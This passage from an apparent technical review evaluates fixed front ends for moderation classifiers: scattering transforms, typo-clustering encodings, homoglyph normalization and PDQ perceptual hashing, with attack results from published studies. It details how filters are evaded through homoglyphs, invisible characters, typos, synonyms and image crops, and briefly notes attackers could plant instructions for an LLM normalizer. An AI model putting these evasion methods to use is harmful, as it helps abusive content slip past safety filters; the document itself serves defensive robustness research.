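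Thermometer encoding, another fixed front end, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes in brightness usually leave the row unchanged, which resembles the argument for an invariant component. Its designers measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of eight shades. Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard steps with smooth ramps when calculating the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. A tiny change can push a value over a nearby step, and an attacker can choose from 3,072 values in each image.

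The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The stronger attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks. A front end that interferes with gradients can therefore make a classifier easier to fool.

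Randomness did not make these defenses robust. One of them rescaled each image to a random size and padded it at random. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging gradients over random draws, although its designers had called an attack over all the random choices "computationally *impossible*". Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

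A later defense, BaRT, applied many random transformations in random order, and its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses. They trained a small network to imitate each transformation so that they could compute gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues found that these imitations were poor. Each output pixel could depend only on inputs fewer than 11 pixels away, while cropping a 224×224 photo can move its contents much further. When they rebuilt BaRT and attacked it using the imitations, it still classified 52% of the Imagenette photos correctly. Accuracy fell to 25% when they used exact gradients wherever these existed. It fell to 36% when they computed gradients as if the transformations did nothing, so even this attack was stronger than the one using the imitations.

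*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* concludes more broadly that most such defenses have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) adds that randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason for it. Adding noise to scattering is partly justified, because noise after a stable front end can also be used to obtain a smoothing certificate, but Su and Kempe did not choose the noise for that purpose or calculate any certificates.

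Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of obfuscated gradients. These include single-step attacks working better than multi-step ones, attackers without access to the network doing better than those with full access, and larger edits not succeeding more often. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, since the signs don't cover every case.

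A checklist cannot replace an adaptive attack, which someone has to design after the defense is complete and again after every change to the defense. The attacker should also have a generous computing budget because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

Random front ends may still be useful. The defense that Sitawarin and colleagues tuned had 29.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after their strongest attack, compared with 0% for an ordinary network, and this may well be real robustness. But two standard forms of adversarial training kept 45.3% and 46.9%, with about the same clean accuracy and no need for repeated runs.

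### How robust other classifiers are on the same photos

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists results for CIFAR-10 under the same limit of eight shades. For each model, it gives the lowest accuracy recorded under any known attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarially trained network (2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
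| Most robust network on the list (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Su and Kempe's scattering with noise of 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Su and Kempe's scattering with noise of 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% |

RobustBench does not rely on AutoAttack alone, because AutoAttack can overestimate a network's robustness. The network in second place kept 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.1% under an attack adapted to its design. Another defense's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% under further runs of standard attacks, one of them with 30 restarts.

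The whole gap can't fairly be attributed to the scattering transform, because the leading network is far larger than Su and Kempe's and its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The small adversarially trained baseline is a better comparison, and it reached only 26.2%. Su and Kempe did not combine scattering with adversarial training, so we can't tell from their results whether scattering would improve a network that is already robust.

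The certified network from Melis and colleagues has 53.7% clean accuracy and a proven robust accuracy of at least 35.8% under the same limit. Scattering with noise of 0.1 has a similar clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is at most 20.7%. The certified network is therefore more robust, and better attacks on either one could not change that ranking.

Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The adversarially trained networks averaged 87.5% clean accuracy, 7.6 points below the ordinary ones, and 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The noise in Su and Kempe's experiment reduced clean accuracy by about 20 points at a strength of 0.1 and 30 at 0.2, and provided less robustness than adversarial training.

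### What scattering costs without an attacker

The scattering transform itself lowers accuracy much less than the noise does. Oyallon and colleagues replaced the first layers of a ResNet with a scattering transform whose window was about eight pixels wide. They trained this hybrid and an ordinary ResNet-18 on ImageNet with the same settings.

| | Scattering + ResNet-10 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
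| Correct first guess | 68.7% | 68.9% |
| Correct answer among five guesses | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| Learned parameters | 12.8 million | 11.7 million |

The fixed layers lowered the score by 0.2 points, which hardly matters. The same group showed that the transform keeps most of an image as long as its window is small. They searched for images with the same scattering outputs as a 256×256 photo. With windows of up to 16 pixels, they recovered a good copy of the photo. At 32 and 64 pixels, the outputs still matched almost perfectly, but corners and borders were wrong. At 128 pixels, little more than texture was left. A safety classifier that receives the outputs of a transform with such a wide window could confuse pictures that people would easily tell apart.

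Hybrids lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best one got 93.1% right, while a comparable ordinary network got 95.7%, so the hybrid made 60% more errors. Oyallon and colleagues point out that they mostly reused training settings that others had spent years tuning for ordinary networks. But later designs did not close the gap, and *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still describes a significant difference between hybrids and fully learned networks. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 was a modest standard even in 2018, when a much deeper ResNet got 78.3% right.

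Computing time is a smaller concern. On a graphics card of that period, the transform took 1.5 seconds for 128 colour images of 256×256 pixels, or about 12 milliseconds each. It can be much slower with wider windows or other software. Fichera and colleagues needed 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per image with a 128-pixel window, roughly as long as a small learned network took on the same hardware.

#### An advantage with few examples

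With little training data, the hybrids did better than ordinary networks. Oyallon and colleagues trained both on small subsets of CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Scattering hybrid | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| 500 | 54.7% | 46.5% |
| 1,000 | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| 50,000 | 93.1% | 95.7% |

An ordinary network has to learn from examples that a slightly shifted or stretched dog is still a dog, while the scattering transform has much of this invariance built in. On STL-10, a collection of larger photos, the hybrid reached 76.0% accuracy with 1,000 training images, compared with 70.1% for the best earlier network trained on labelled images alone. Learning from fewer examples could be useful for moderation, because a platform may have only a few hundred examples of a new kind of harmful image.

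However, these comparisons were with networks trained from scratch. Developers can now take a large network already trained on millions of images and adjust it with a few examples. Fichera and colleagues compared scattering with the features of such networks, training on 1,000 images and testing on images from different hospitals or countries. Scattering had the lowest average error in measuring the area of cell nuclei in tissue samples, 392 pixels compared with 447 for the best pretrained network. In estimating wealth from satellite photos, its error was higher, 0.64 compared with 0.53. The first task probably depends mostly on texture, while the second also requires recognizing roads, roofs and fields. Most moderation tasks seem closer to the second. The tests did not include attacks on the classifiers.

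### A learned layer before the wavelets

The start of a network, where a fixed front end sits by definition, may be the wrong place for a scattering transform. In *A Learnable ScatterNet*, Cotter and Kingsbury (2019) took an ordinary network with six learned layers for CIFAR-10 and replaced one layer at a time with a scattering layer. Their scattering layer applies one round of small wavelets and absolute values, then a learned mixture of the results. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, they used eight layers.

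| Layer replaced | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | Tiny ImageNet, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 84.4% | 59.1% |
| First | 91.3% | 82.8% | 57.7% |
| Second | 91.8% | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Third | 92.3% | 85.3% | 59.8% |

Replacing the first layer reduced accuracy on every dataset, while replacing the third improved it. The loss from replacing the first layer was larger with less training data, contrary to what the results with few examples suggest. The two experiments differ in many ways, including wavelet size, but scattering's advantage with little data evidently depends on the design.

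Cotter and Kingsbury then built a full hybrid with two rounds of wavelets, which classified 89.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Putting one small learned layer before the wavelets raised this to 91.6%. The layer also increased the number of multiplications per image by about half, from 165 to 251 million, so some of the gain may come from the larger network. A learned mixing step between the two rounds of wavelets raised accuracy almost as much, to 91.1%, with only 167 million multiplications.

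A learned layer placed before the wavelets can enlarge a small edit, so the bounds on the scattering transform no longer apply to the original image. Restricting the layer so that it never increases distances would restore the bound for noise but not the one for warps, because the layer may still turn a smooth warp of the image into some other kind of change. Cotter and Kingsbury argue that mixing between the rounds preserves both bounds if the mixing weights never increase distances, though they did not impose this limit in the experiments described here.

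### No test in a moderation classifier

None of these experiments put a scattering transform inside a moderation classifier. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with equal numbers of each. A moderation classifier receives large photos, screenshots and memes, nearly all of them harmless, and people try to evade it by cropping, mirroring or covering parts of the picture. A loss of 0.2 points on ImageNet therefore gives little idea of how many more false alarms a moderation classifier would raise.

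A useful test would compare the same moderation network trained with and without scattering, with an attacker adapting to each version. The attacks would include small warps as well as pixel changes, and the test would measure how many harmful images get through at the same false alarm rate. It should also include a version with adversarial training, the alternative that scattering would have to outperform.

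## Experiments with fixed encodings and character normalization on text

Fixed front ends have done better on text than wavelets have on images. A message is a sequence of discrete symbols, so a front end can be exactly invariant to some edits. Those edits then can't change the output of the learned part g, however sensitive g is. Researchers have tested this on typos, look-alike letters and invisible characters.

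### Merging words that share a typo

In the threat model of Jones and colleagues, the attacker may put one typo in every word. A typo inserts, deletes or replaces a letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters stay the same, because studies of reading suggest that this keeps the word recognizable. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions, and the film reviews in their tests have about 10⁹⁷ on average.

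Their front end handles each word separately. Jones and colleagues sorted 100,000 common English words into clusters, and the front end uses these clusters as follows:

- It replaces a word on the list with the most frequent word in its cluster.
- If a word is not on the list but could be a typo of listed words, the front end treats it as the most frequent of them.
- It replaces anything else with a placeholder for an unknown word.

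The hard part is choosing the clusters. Suppose the list contains only "at", "abet", "about" and "aunt". Some of these words have typos in common:

| Words | A typo they share |
|---|---|
| at, aunt | aut |
| at, abet | aet |
| aunt, abet | auet |
| abet, about | abot |

Complete invariance requires merging all words that share a typo, which can also put words that don't share one in the same cluster. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but "abet" connects them, so they all end up in one cluster. On the full list, the same rule merges "gun" with "gin", which a safety classifier might well need to tell apart.

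### Stability against fidelity

Jones and colleagues also built a less strict encoding that allows a few words to change cluster if this keeps frequent words apart. It minimizes a combination of two costs:

- stability cost = the sum over all words w of ρ(w) · N(w)
- fidelity cost = the sum over all words w of ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²
- total = γ · fidelity cost + (1 − γ) · stability cost

Here ρ(w) is the word's relative frequency, and N(w) is the number of clusters that the word and its typos can map to. The vector v(w) has a 1 in the word's position and 0 everywhere else, and μ(w) is the average of these vectors over the word's cluster, weighted by frequency. The fidelity penalty is zero if every word has its own cluster. Adding a rare word to a frequent word's cluster raises the penalty only slightly, because g will treat the cluster as the frequent word and usually be right. Merging two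 frequent words raises it much more.

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At γ = 0 only stability counts, so everything that shares a typo is merged again. A program starts with every word in its own cluster, repeatedly makes the merge that lowers the total most, and stops when no merge lowers it.

Suppose "at" makes up 60% of the words in the small example, "about" 30%, "aunt" 8% and "abet" 2%. With γ = 0.3, the value that Jones and colleagues used, the costs are:

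| Clusters | Stability cost | Fidelity cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word on its own | 1.14 | 0 | 0.80 |
| "at", "aunt" and "abet" together, "about" on its own | 1.02 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| All four together | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

When each word has its own cluster, "abet" and its typos can fall into four different clusters. In the middle row they can fall into only two, because "abot" is still grouped with "about". The other three words can't change cluster, so an attacker can disguise only "abet", the rarest word, and g can still distinguish "at" from "about".

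### Checking every permitted typo

Because most words can land in only one cluster, a sentence has few possible encodings, however many ways there are to misspell it. If 18 words of a 20-word message have one possible encoding, one has two and one has three, then all the misspelled versions of the message produce only 2 × 3 = 6 different inputs to g. A tester can run g on all six, and if every answer is right, no permitted combination of typos can cause an error.

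This gives the exact robust accuracy instead of a bound. With the less strict encoding, 66% of the film reviews had a single possible encoding, and most had fewer than nine. For the 0.009% of test examples with more than 10,000 encodings, Jones and colleagues assumed the attacker would succeed.

Only testers need these repeated runs. In daily use, the system looks up each word and runs g once.

Jones and colleagues tested the encodings on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In one task, the model decides whether a film review is positive. In the others, it compares two pieces of text, such as deciding whether they mean the same thing or whether one follows from the other. The learned part was BERT. Trying every typo was impossible for systems without an encoding, so the researchers used an attack that tried only a few typos per word. The table gives averages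 over the six tasks.

| System | Clean accuracy | Under the limited attack | Under every permitted typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT trained on misspelled examples too | 83.1% | 12.2% | at most 12.2% |
| Learned typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | at most 35.3% |
| Encoding that merges all words sharing a typo, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Less strict encoding, then BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

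The less strict encoding raised robust accuracy by at least 64 points over plain BERT. It also had higher robust accuracy than the stricter encoding, because its clean accuracy was higher. The stricter encoding is not completely invariant in practice either, because words missing from the list can still change cluster. Jones and colleagues found that four misspelled words were enough to do all the damage that typos could do to the encoded system, so the gain does not depend on an attacker who misspells everything.

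The drawback is that clean accuracy fell by 10.1 points, though the loss varied by task. Accuracy fell by only 3.9 points in recognizing that two news sentences mean the same thing, but by 15.5 points in the largest task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the film reviews, the task most like content filtering, the error rate rose from 6.2% to 16.9%. A moderation service would probably rather accept some mistakes caused by typos than have its false alarms nearly triple.

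#### An invariance that costs less

Jones and colleagues also considered an attacker who can arbitrarily reorder the inner letters of every word. The front end can neutralize this by keeping the first and last letters in place and alphabetizing the rest. A limited attack of this kind reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. With the encoding, BERT's accuracy was 81.4% whether or not the text was attacked.

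This invariance lowered performance by 4.8 points instead of 10.1, although it allows more drastic edits to long words. The drop is probably smaller because anything an attacker can reach by scrambling a word twice can also be reached by scrambling it once. The encoding therefore merges "form" with "from" and "united" with "untied", but not long chains of words linked by successive edits. Exact invariance reduces performance least when the permitted edits already divide the inputs into separate groups like this.

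#### The learned alternative

The typo corrector in the table is also a front end, but a learned one, a neural network that Jones and colleagues trained on random typos to restore the original words. A perfect corrector would be better than any clustering, because it would remove typos without merging different words. This one lowered clean accuracy by 8 points, almost as much as the encoding did, and then failed on more than half of the remaining examples under attack. A wrong correction can turn a misspelled word into almost any other word, so nobody can list and check every possible output.

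The encoding's guarantee covers only the typos its designers allowed for. "K1ll" contains a digit and is not a permitted typo, so the front end would replace it with the placeholder, and g would have to infer the missing word from the rest of the sentence. Putting spaces between the letters would also get around the encoding.

### Typos after BERT

These were 2020 models, and later ones handle typos better. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a 2025 survey, lists robust encodings among several experimental representations, alongside models that process text as an image so that "o", "O" and "0" start out similar. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes representing each piece of text by its bytes and their positions, so that replacing one letter leaves most of the representation unchanged. The image and byte designs provide something closer to stability than invariance, since g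 still receives a slightly different input.

Large language models have no such front end and still lose accuracy on text with typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos in up to 16 places in questions that each model had answered correctly. All the models lost accuracy, though larger ones lost less than smaller ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typos did the least harm in English and more in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. The accuracy of Google's Gemma models fell by 11.9% in Russian, even though Russian training data is plentiful.

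The case for a typo encoding in English is therefore weaker than it was in 2020. A current model would have higher clean accuracy and might infer from context which of two merged words the writer meant, so the 10-point loss may not apply to it either.

### What standard normalization merges

Look-alike characters are easier for a fixed front end to handle because, in principle, each one imitates a single letter. Unicode's standard normalization forms, which programmers often try first, were not designed to replace look-alikes with the letters they imitate.

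Unicode has several ways to store some characters. For example, é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. NFC normalization combines such pairs into one character and NFD splits them up, so either one makes both spellings of é identical. NFKC and NFKD do the same and also replace variants of a character with the plain one, such as wide letters from East Asian fonts or the ornate 𝔗 used in mathematics. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* page recommends NFC for general text because NFKC and NFKD lose information. For example, NFKC turns 10² into 102.

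| Pair | NFC | NFKC | Unicode's skeleton procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| é as one character, and e with a separate accent | merges | merges | merges |
| 𝔗 and T | keeps apart | merges | merges |
| Cyrillic а and Latin a | keeps apart | keeps apart | merges |

*Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a paper on homoglyphs and emojis in language research, explains the two kinds of equivalence behind the normalization forms NFC and NFKC. Characters that NFC merges should look and behave the same. NFKC also merges characters that have the same abstract meaning but look different. The standard forms don't merge the Cyrillic and Latin a, which look the same but belong to different alphabets, because merging them would be a mistake in most software.

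Undoing this substitution requires a table that matches each look-alike with the letter it resembles. *Stringalign* (2026) notes that Unicode publishes two such lists: a long one for finding security problems and a shorter one of characters that many typefaces draw identically.

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, compared NFKC with a small table of look-alike characters on a classifier that detects AI-written text. Such detectors are not safety classifiers in the usual sense, but people evade both with the same characters, and much of the recent testing uses detectors. Replacing a fifth of the letters with homoglyphs got 41% of AI-written texts past the detector. Applying NFKC first left that rate at 41%, while applying the table reduced it to 2%. The test covered one detector and only English text. At its normal threshold, the detector also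 flagged 76.3% of formal texts written by people, an error that no character table can fix.

How much a homoglyph table helps depends on the learned part of the detector. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) compares two detectors of fraudulent business email on tampered messages. The one that uses hand-picked features caught 93.12% with a full table but only 50.72% with an empty one. The other, which counts words and short phrases, caught almost 99% either way, presumably because enough words were still intact.

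### Why a longer table can be worse

Unicode 17.0 defines 159,801 characters, according to SANS ISC, which monitors internet attacks, so a short table of look-alikes is bound to miss some. But Shill and Nandi (2026) found in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that a longer table can do more harm than good. They tested nine AI-text detectors with a hand-picked table of 47 pairs and with the 1,861 entries in Unicode's long list that map to basic Latin letters, digits or symbols.

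| | 47 pairs | 1,861 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes replaced | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unedited documents changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detection of edited AI text, compared with unedited | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Detectors that falsely flagged more unedited human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The long list replaced far more of the look-alikes but did not improve detection. One problem is that it does not always restore the original letter. For example, it replaces a look-alike of the capital I with a lowercase l, which looks much the same to a reader but is a different input for g.

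This result is predictable because the list was designed for a different purpose. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) describes the skeleton as an intermediate form for comparing two strings, similar to a hash code and not intended for display. The comparison works whether both strings turn into "I" or both into "l", but the choice greatly affects a classifier trained on ordinary English. The Consortium also warns that skeletons can change between Unicode versions, so an update could change the inputs of a classifier that nobody has retrained.

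Shill and Nandi found that normalization can also reduce false alarms. Most tests edit only the text that the classifier should catch, but Shill and Nandi also edited human-written text. Inserting invisible characters made one detector flag 98% of human documents, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Deleting those characters brought the rate back to 1%. This matters even without an attack, because formatting can add invisible characters to an innocent writer's text.

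### Letting a language model restore the text

Any table of homoglyphs needs updating as new ones appear. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, found that new homoglyphs appeared in a collection of offensive tweets every year from 2009 to 2022. They therefore tried language models as normalizers, since a model can use context to identify which letter a strange symbol stands for.

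The experiment tested four published hate-speech classifiers on 700 real tweets containing homoglyphs (characters that look like other characters), mostly Cyrillic. For comparison, people had restored the Latin letters by hand. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, normalized the tweets either by rewriting them directly or by filling in the blanks after a program had removed every non-Latin character. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged tweets that are hateful with the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1.

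| Text that the classifiers received | Used as published | After further training on such text |
|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 0.24–0.52 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Output of existing tools | at most 0.52 | at most 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini, filling in blanks | 0.49–0.62 | 0.84–0.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini, rewriting | 0.56–0.69 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Restored by people | 0.57–0.71 | 0.91–0.94 |

For the classifiers used as published, direct rewriting always scored within 0.02 of human restoration. The best score with any existing tool was 0.52, no better than the best score without normalization. Filling in blanks worked less well, partly because some words consisted entirely of homoglyphs, so none of their original letters remained. Further training on the original tweets also recovered much of the loss but requires labelled examples.

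The comparison is unfair to fixed normalizers because none of the four existing tools used a table of look-alike letters. Two were the standard forms NFC and NFKD, which don't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. The other two, Unidecode and cyrtranslit, convert letters by sound. The Cyrillic р looks like a Latin p but sounds like an r, so these tools turn a "paypal" whose first letter is Cyrillic into "raypal".

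The same distinction appears in the documentation of translit, a text-cleaning library that does use Unicode's table. Its *Adversarial-Text Defense* page reports how often a tool produces the same output for the original and edited texts, which is the condition a(x) = a(x′). In the makers' own measurements, tools that go by sound met this condition for about half of the texts, and translit met it for all. But the test used 36 pairs of letters from the table itself, so a perfect score shows little more than that the software works.

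The same page also cites less favorable results from other researchers. About 89% of the look-alike letters that one deep-learning search found are missing from translit's data. On real phishing messages, a character lookup table restored about 35% of the altered words, while a model that used context restored about 96%.

Language models are therefore probably better at restoring text that nobody has designed to fool them. But they offer no guarantee, and attackers can target them too, as the typo corrector's fall from 78.2% to 35.3% shows. An attacker could search for spellings that the model restores incorrectly, or put instructions to it in the tweet. Running even a small language model on every message also takes far more computing time than using a table.

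An operator can combine the two by applying the table before the language model, which keeps the guarantee for characters in the table, whereas the reverse order would lose it. With the table first, the model receives the same text whether or not the sender used look-alikes from the table, so the guarantee holds regardless of what the model does.

### Normalizing training data, incoming text or both

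Developers who add a normalizer also have to decide whether to apply it to the training data. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, compared all the combinations for an AI-text detector and got the best result by normalizing only the incoming text, even though g then learned from a different kind of text than it later received. They tested on RAID, a benchmark with human and AI texts in their original form and under eleven kinds of edit. The table shows the share of AI texts caught at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of human texts.

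| Training text | Incoming text | All test texts | Unedited texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% | 96.98% |

Their explanation is that normalization removes useful examples from the training data, so the detector never learns what edited text looks like. RAID contains the same documents several times with different edits. After normalization, a document with homoglyphs is identical to its unedited original, so deduplication removes it. In a sample they checked, this happened to 35.4% of the RAID texts.

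This explanation fits the 79.48% well, where a detector without such examples receives raw text. That detector caught 11.05% of the AI texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with invisible characters. The explanation is less convincing for the lead of 96.57% over 94.52%, because the normalizer removes these edits before either detector receives the text. The lead was already 1.54 points on unedited texts, so most of it has little to do with attacks. It may come from the larger training set or from chance. Each result is from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration that differed only in their random seed were up to 10.68 points apart.

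The benefit of normalizing incoming text is much clearer. A detector trained on raw text caught 85.78% of AI texts with homoglyphs and 73.80% of those with invisible characters. With a normalizer in front, it caught 96.98% of both, the same as for unedited texts, which is what exact invariance implies. Normalization hardly changed the detection rates for other types of edit.

On two other English test collections, which contain no such characters, detection rates were the same to four decimal places with the normalizer on or off. For English, a well-chosen table therefore appears to reduce clean accuracy very little, and developers can add it to an existing classifier without retraining. Typo encodings reduce clean accuracy more and require retraining.

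### The cost for other scripts

Normalization does much more harm to people who write in other scripts. A table that turns Cyrillic look-alikes into Latin letters does so whether a Cyrillic letter is a disguise or part of a Russian word. The documentation for translit warns that its normalizer for guardrails turns Москва, the Russian name for Moscow, into "mocĸвa", which mixes the two alphabets. A classifier that understands Russian would do better with the original. According to the library's developers, normalizing Cyrillic text towards Latin reduced one model for such text to near-chance performance. The translit library also notes that a cruder method, dropping every character outside basic English, deletes a Russian message completely.

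Invisible characters have legitimate uses too. The Unicode Consortium gives a Persian example in which the same letters mean "names" without an invisible character and "a letter" with it. In Sinhala, removing one changes how the name Sri Lanka looks so much that readers would not accept the result. Some emojis also depend on them. Di Cristofaro explains that the face with spiral eyes consists of two emojis and an invisible joiner, so a normalizer that deletes the joiner turns one symbol into two.

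Normalization can cause errors even in languages that use the Latin alphabet. The normalizer that Mady and colleagues used also removes accents, which hardly matters in English. In Spanish, it would turn "años" (years) into "anos" (anuses), and a filter for sexual content might then flag a birthday message. Mady and colleagues tested only English and leave open whether their results hold for other scripts. According to Di Cristofaro, reliable tools for non-Latin scripts are scarce in general because most software is designed for English.

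One remedy is to normalize only words that mix alphabets. The disguised "pаypаl" mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, while Москва is all Cyrillic. Unicode publishes rules for detecting such mixtures, but an attacker can get around them by replacing every letter. The Unicode Consortium's example is "ѕсоре", which looks like "scope" but is entirely Cyrillic. Among the 2,433 disguised spellings that Cooper and colleagues collected from tweets, 172 also consisted only of homoglyphs.

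Another remedy, which translit supports, is to normalize each message towards its main script. This protects Russian messages and catches the word "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters in an English sentence, but it garbles Russian names in English sentences.

An operator could also run the classifier on both the original and the normalized text and act on the higher score. If the normalized version of a threat scores above the threshold, replacing its letters with look-alikes from the table won't get it past the classifier. The classifier also still sees Russian messages in their original form. However, this doubles the computation and adds any false alarms caused by text that normalization garbles.

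Digits raise a similar problem. A normalizer could turn 1 into i and 0 into o to catch "k1ll" and "b0mb", but this would corrupt prices, quantities and version numbers, so translit leaves digits unchanged.

### Synonyms, paraphrase and hints

A character table does not help if the sender chooses different words. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, which kept the meaning better than automatic paraphrasing did. Binoculars, a detector that relies on how predictable each word is, caught 74% of the AI texts before this edit and 30% after. Cleaning the text made no difference because the new words used ordinary letters.

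The size of that drop does not carry over to safety classifiers. Binoculars relies on signs of who wrote a text, and synonyms erase some of them. A classifier for threats depends more on the text's meaning, which synonyms mostly preserve. In the same test, detectors trained on labelled examples dropped much less, one of them from 23% to 17%.

Shill and Nandi also tried using a paraphraser as a front end, because an attacker can't choose the wording of the paraphrase. For one detector, the chance of ranking a random AI text above a random human one fell from 95% to 81%, even on unedited texts, because the paraphraser replaced the style that the detector relies on. A safety classifier might lose less, but it would depend on another learned component that comes with no guarantee.

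Jones and colleagues expect that their clusters could also cover synonyms, but the chaining problem would be severe. "Kill" can mean "finish" in some sentences, and "finish" can mean "complete" in others, so a fully invariant encoding would have to give "kill" and "complete" the same output. Jones and colleagues consider rearranged or inserted sentences even harder to handle, because an encoding that processes each word separately does not remove changes in word order or length.

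A fixed front end cannot match hints to explicit statements. "I will hurt you" and "It would be a shame if something happened to your family" have almost no words in common. To give both the same output, the front end would already have to recognize a threat, which is the task of the learned part.

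## Tests of perceptual hashes for known images

A platform can detect copies of a known harmful image without a classifier by keeping the image's perceptual hash on a list and comparing the hash of each upload with that list. In the form f(x) = g(a(x)), a is the hash function and g is the comparison, which needs no training.

A hash contains no information about what makes an image harmful, so this method finds only known images. A new violent photograph will normally match nothing on the list, even if its subject is similar to that of a listed image, so hash matching can supplement a classifier but can't replace it.

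### How PDQ turns an image into 256 bits

Facebook, now Meta, published the code of its hash PDQ in 2019. The announcement, Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), credits much of the design to an older hash called pHash. People designed every step by hand. The documentation of a free version on pkg.go.dev lists them:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512×512 pixels.
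2. Replace the colours with brightness.
3. Blur the result and shrink it to 64×64.
4. Apply a cosine transform and keep a 16×16 block of numbers.
5. Write 1 for each number above the median and 0 for the rest.

Brightness is a weighted sum of red, green and blue, with weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 in the source code of another version, *pdq hasher.go*. The cosine transform expresses the small grey image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and calculates the strength of each. PDQ keeps the strengths of the 256 broadest patterns, so it ignores colour and fine detail.

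The last step also discards the strength of each pattern. Suppose there were only four numbers, 9, 4, −1 and −3. Their median is 1.5, so the hash is 1100. Doubling the contrast of the image doubles all four numbers and the median, so the hash stays the same. If an edit changes the numbers to 9, 1, 2 and −3, the median is still 1.5 but the hash becomes 1010. Two bits change because half the numbers are always above the median, so one can't drop below it without another rising above it.

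Meta recommends treating two images as a match if their hashes differ in at most 31 of the 256 bits. Unrelated images differ in about 128 on average. (Some tests use a limit of 30, which is the same rule in practice because the number of differing bits is nearly always even.)

The cosine transform is stable, like the scattering transform, but the comparison with the median is not, because a tiny change can move a number from just above the median to below it and flip its bit.

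Microsoft's PhotoDNA is also hand-designed, but its hash is a list of 144 numbers instead of a string of bits. Apple's NeuralHash produces 96 bits with a neural network, which Apple trained to give similar hashes to an image and its scaled or rotated copies. Because the network learned this tolerance from examples, nobody can work out from its design which edits leave the hash unchanged, as one can for contrast changes in PDQ.

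### Ordinary edits

The largest test of PDQ on real case material comes from the Australian Federal Police. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) took 225,887 images from ten child abuse investigations, edited them in ways that are common when people share files, and checked whether the edited copies still matched the originals.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Saving in another file format | 99.96% matched |
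| Shrinking to 256 pixels on the longer side | nearly all matched |
| Adding a short text in one corner | the vast majority matched |
| Adding an opaque, colourful logo in one corner | just over half did not match |
| Cropping or rotating | few matched unless the edit was slight |

The design explains these results. Changing an image's format or size hardly affects the broad patterns, while cropping and rotating move everything in the picture relative to them. PDQ's software can also produce extra hashes for mirrored and turned versions of an image. With these, the closest hash of a cropped copy differed by about 57 bits on average, so the limit would have to rise to nearly 60 to catch many cropped copies. Dalins and colleagues warn that both the higher limit and the extra hashes would increase false matches and slow searches.

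Computing time is not a serious obstacle. On a laptop, PDQ processed 90% of the files in about 0.08 seconds or less each, including the time to open the image. An exact fingerprint took about 0.02 seconds.

### Why studies disagree about evasion

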